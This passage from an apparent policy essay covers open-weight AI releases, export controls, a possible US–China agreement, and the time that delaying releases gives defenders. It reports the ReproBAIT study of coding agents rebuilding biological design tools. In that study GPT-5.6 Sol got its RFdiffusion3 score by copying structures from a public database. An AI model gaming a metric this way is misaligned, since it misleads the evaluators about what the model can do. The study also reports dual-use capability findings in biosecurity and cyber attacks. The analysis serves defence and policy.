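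Governments can also control the chips used to train models and the machines that make those chips. This could lengthen the lag but would not affect models already published. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls still impose real costs and delays in chip-making equipment but are unlikely to hold back AI development that spreads through open-weight releases and the people who adapt them.

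The June order may have increased demand for models that export law cannot control. According to an essay in Lawfare, the order damaged trust among users worldwide even though the government reversed it. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

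China's own draft controls of 16 October 2026 list 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. The controls would apply to a company that deploys a restricted model on machines abroad, but not to foreigners' use of it through a website, app or API, which the American order had treated as an export. They would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft would give Beijing a legal means of stopping some releases, but there is little sign in it that Beijing intends to stop the publication of model weights.

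### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

A developer that keeps a model's weights and code private can still lose control of what the model does if someone else can rebuild it. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents can rebuild three biological AI tools. ProteinMPNN proposes amino-acid sequences for a given protein shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The third tool, unnamed for commercial reasons, designs molecules. Its developer has published a paper about it but no code or weights.

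Each agent worked for up to 12 hours with one modest graphics chip and no internet. It received training data and either the paper's abstract or the full text. The researchers then compared the rebuilt tool with the original on one measure per tool. A score of 100% means that it did equally well. Every agent made three attempts at each tool under each condition, 72 in all. With the full paper, the average scores were:

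| Agent | Unnamed molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. By comparison, Muthupandiyan and colleagues note that it took dozens of academics to retrain AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures.

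The high scores need careful interpretation. The molecule tool's score is the share of its proposed molecules that are chemically valid, and it doesn't measure whether they have any useful effect. A score above 100% for ProteinMPNN reflects the agent's focus on that one measure and doesn't mean it built a better tool. The agents may also have seen ProteinMPNN's published code in training. An automated check found clear or possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the molecule tool.

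No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score by returning protein structures from a public database. But the RFdiffusion3 developers' training code also scored zero under the same limits, so the agents might do better with more time and computing power.

AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that safeguards based on restricting access to a tool may fail if others can rebuild it from public information. Withholding details of the method gave little protection. Giving the agents the full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2% and made almost no difference for the molecule tool. Withholding the training data may protect better, because the researchers gave it to the agents and did not test whether they could have found it themselves.

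Refusals by hosted models offer some protection. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the task. Kimi K3 did not refuse, and anyone can download it. Righetti and colleagues explain that biosecurity experts used to treat chatbots, which help novices, as a separate risk from biological models, which help experts. That distinction is less useful when an agent can build the biological model, and a law that kept such models private would provide a shorter delay as agents improved.

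### Agreement between governments

Only an agreement that included China could prevent the release of the leading open-weight models. Hall reported in September 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI safety at a meeting that week.

A promise not to publish certain weights would be easier to check than a promise not to train certain models, because a company can train in secret but everyone can see what it publishes. The governments would still have to agree on which abilities are too dangerous to publish and who tests for them before release. Chinese developers would give up a way of reaching customers, while the American companies that already keep their weights private would give up nothing. The Chinese government would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

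### What defenders could do with twelve months

A legislature acting alone can ban the release of the most capable weights or delay it. Suppose the United States delays an open-weight model for twelve months, and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one after five. Defenders then have five months to prepare. A ban would give them the same five months, but American researchers and businesses would permanently lose access to the model. A unilateral ban therefore gives defenders more time than a twelve-month delay only if foreign developers are more than a year behind.

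Even a delay of a few months can be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners who had Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026 found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers could get a comparable model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider comparable, in August. The count is Anthropic's own, and finding a flaw does not fix it. Ament and colleagues explain that in the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked out its attacks from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders would therefore need to use part of any delay to get repairs to users faster.

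With a full twelve months, they could finish some larger jobs, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's move to safer cryptography. The new American policy on DNA screening takes full effect in October 2027, so a model that helps people design viruses would do less damage if it came out in November 2027 than a year earlier, provided the policy survives and DNA companies carry it out. If nobody repairs software or screens orders in the meantime, a delay only postpones the harm.

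A ban makes more sense than a delay for an ability whose first misuse could kill very many people and against which no defence is likely to be ready in a year. It would still need other countries to join. Because a release can't be reversed, a government that is unsure can start with a delay and extend it. It could also keep the delay in place until a particular defence, such as DNA screening, is working.

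The effect of a delay also depends on when it starts. A rule could bar developers from publishing a model's weights until twelve months after the first hosted model reached the same level. Amazon published Ergo 175 days after that point, so it would have had to wait about 190 days more. But the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public and scored higher, so on general ability the wait would have protected nobody and would have sent more American businesses to Kimi. An exception for abilities that people can already download would avoid this, as long as regulators checked each dangerous ability separately. The delay would then apply only to abilities that no open-weight model has yet, where it could still give defenders time to prepare.
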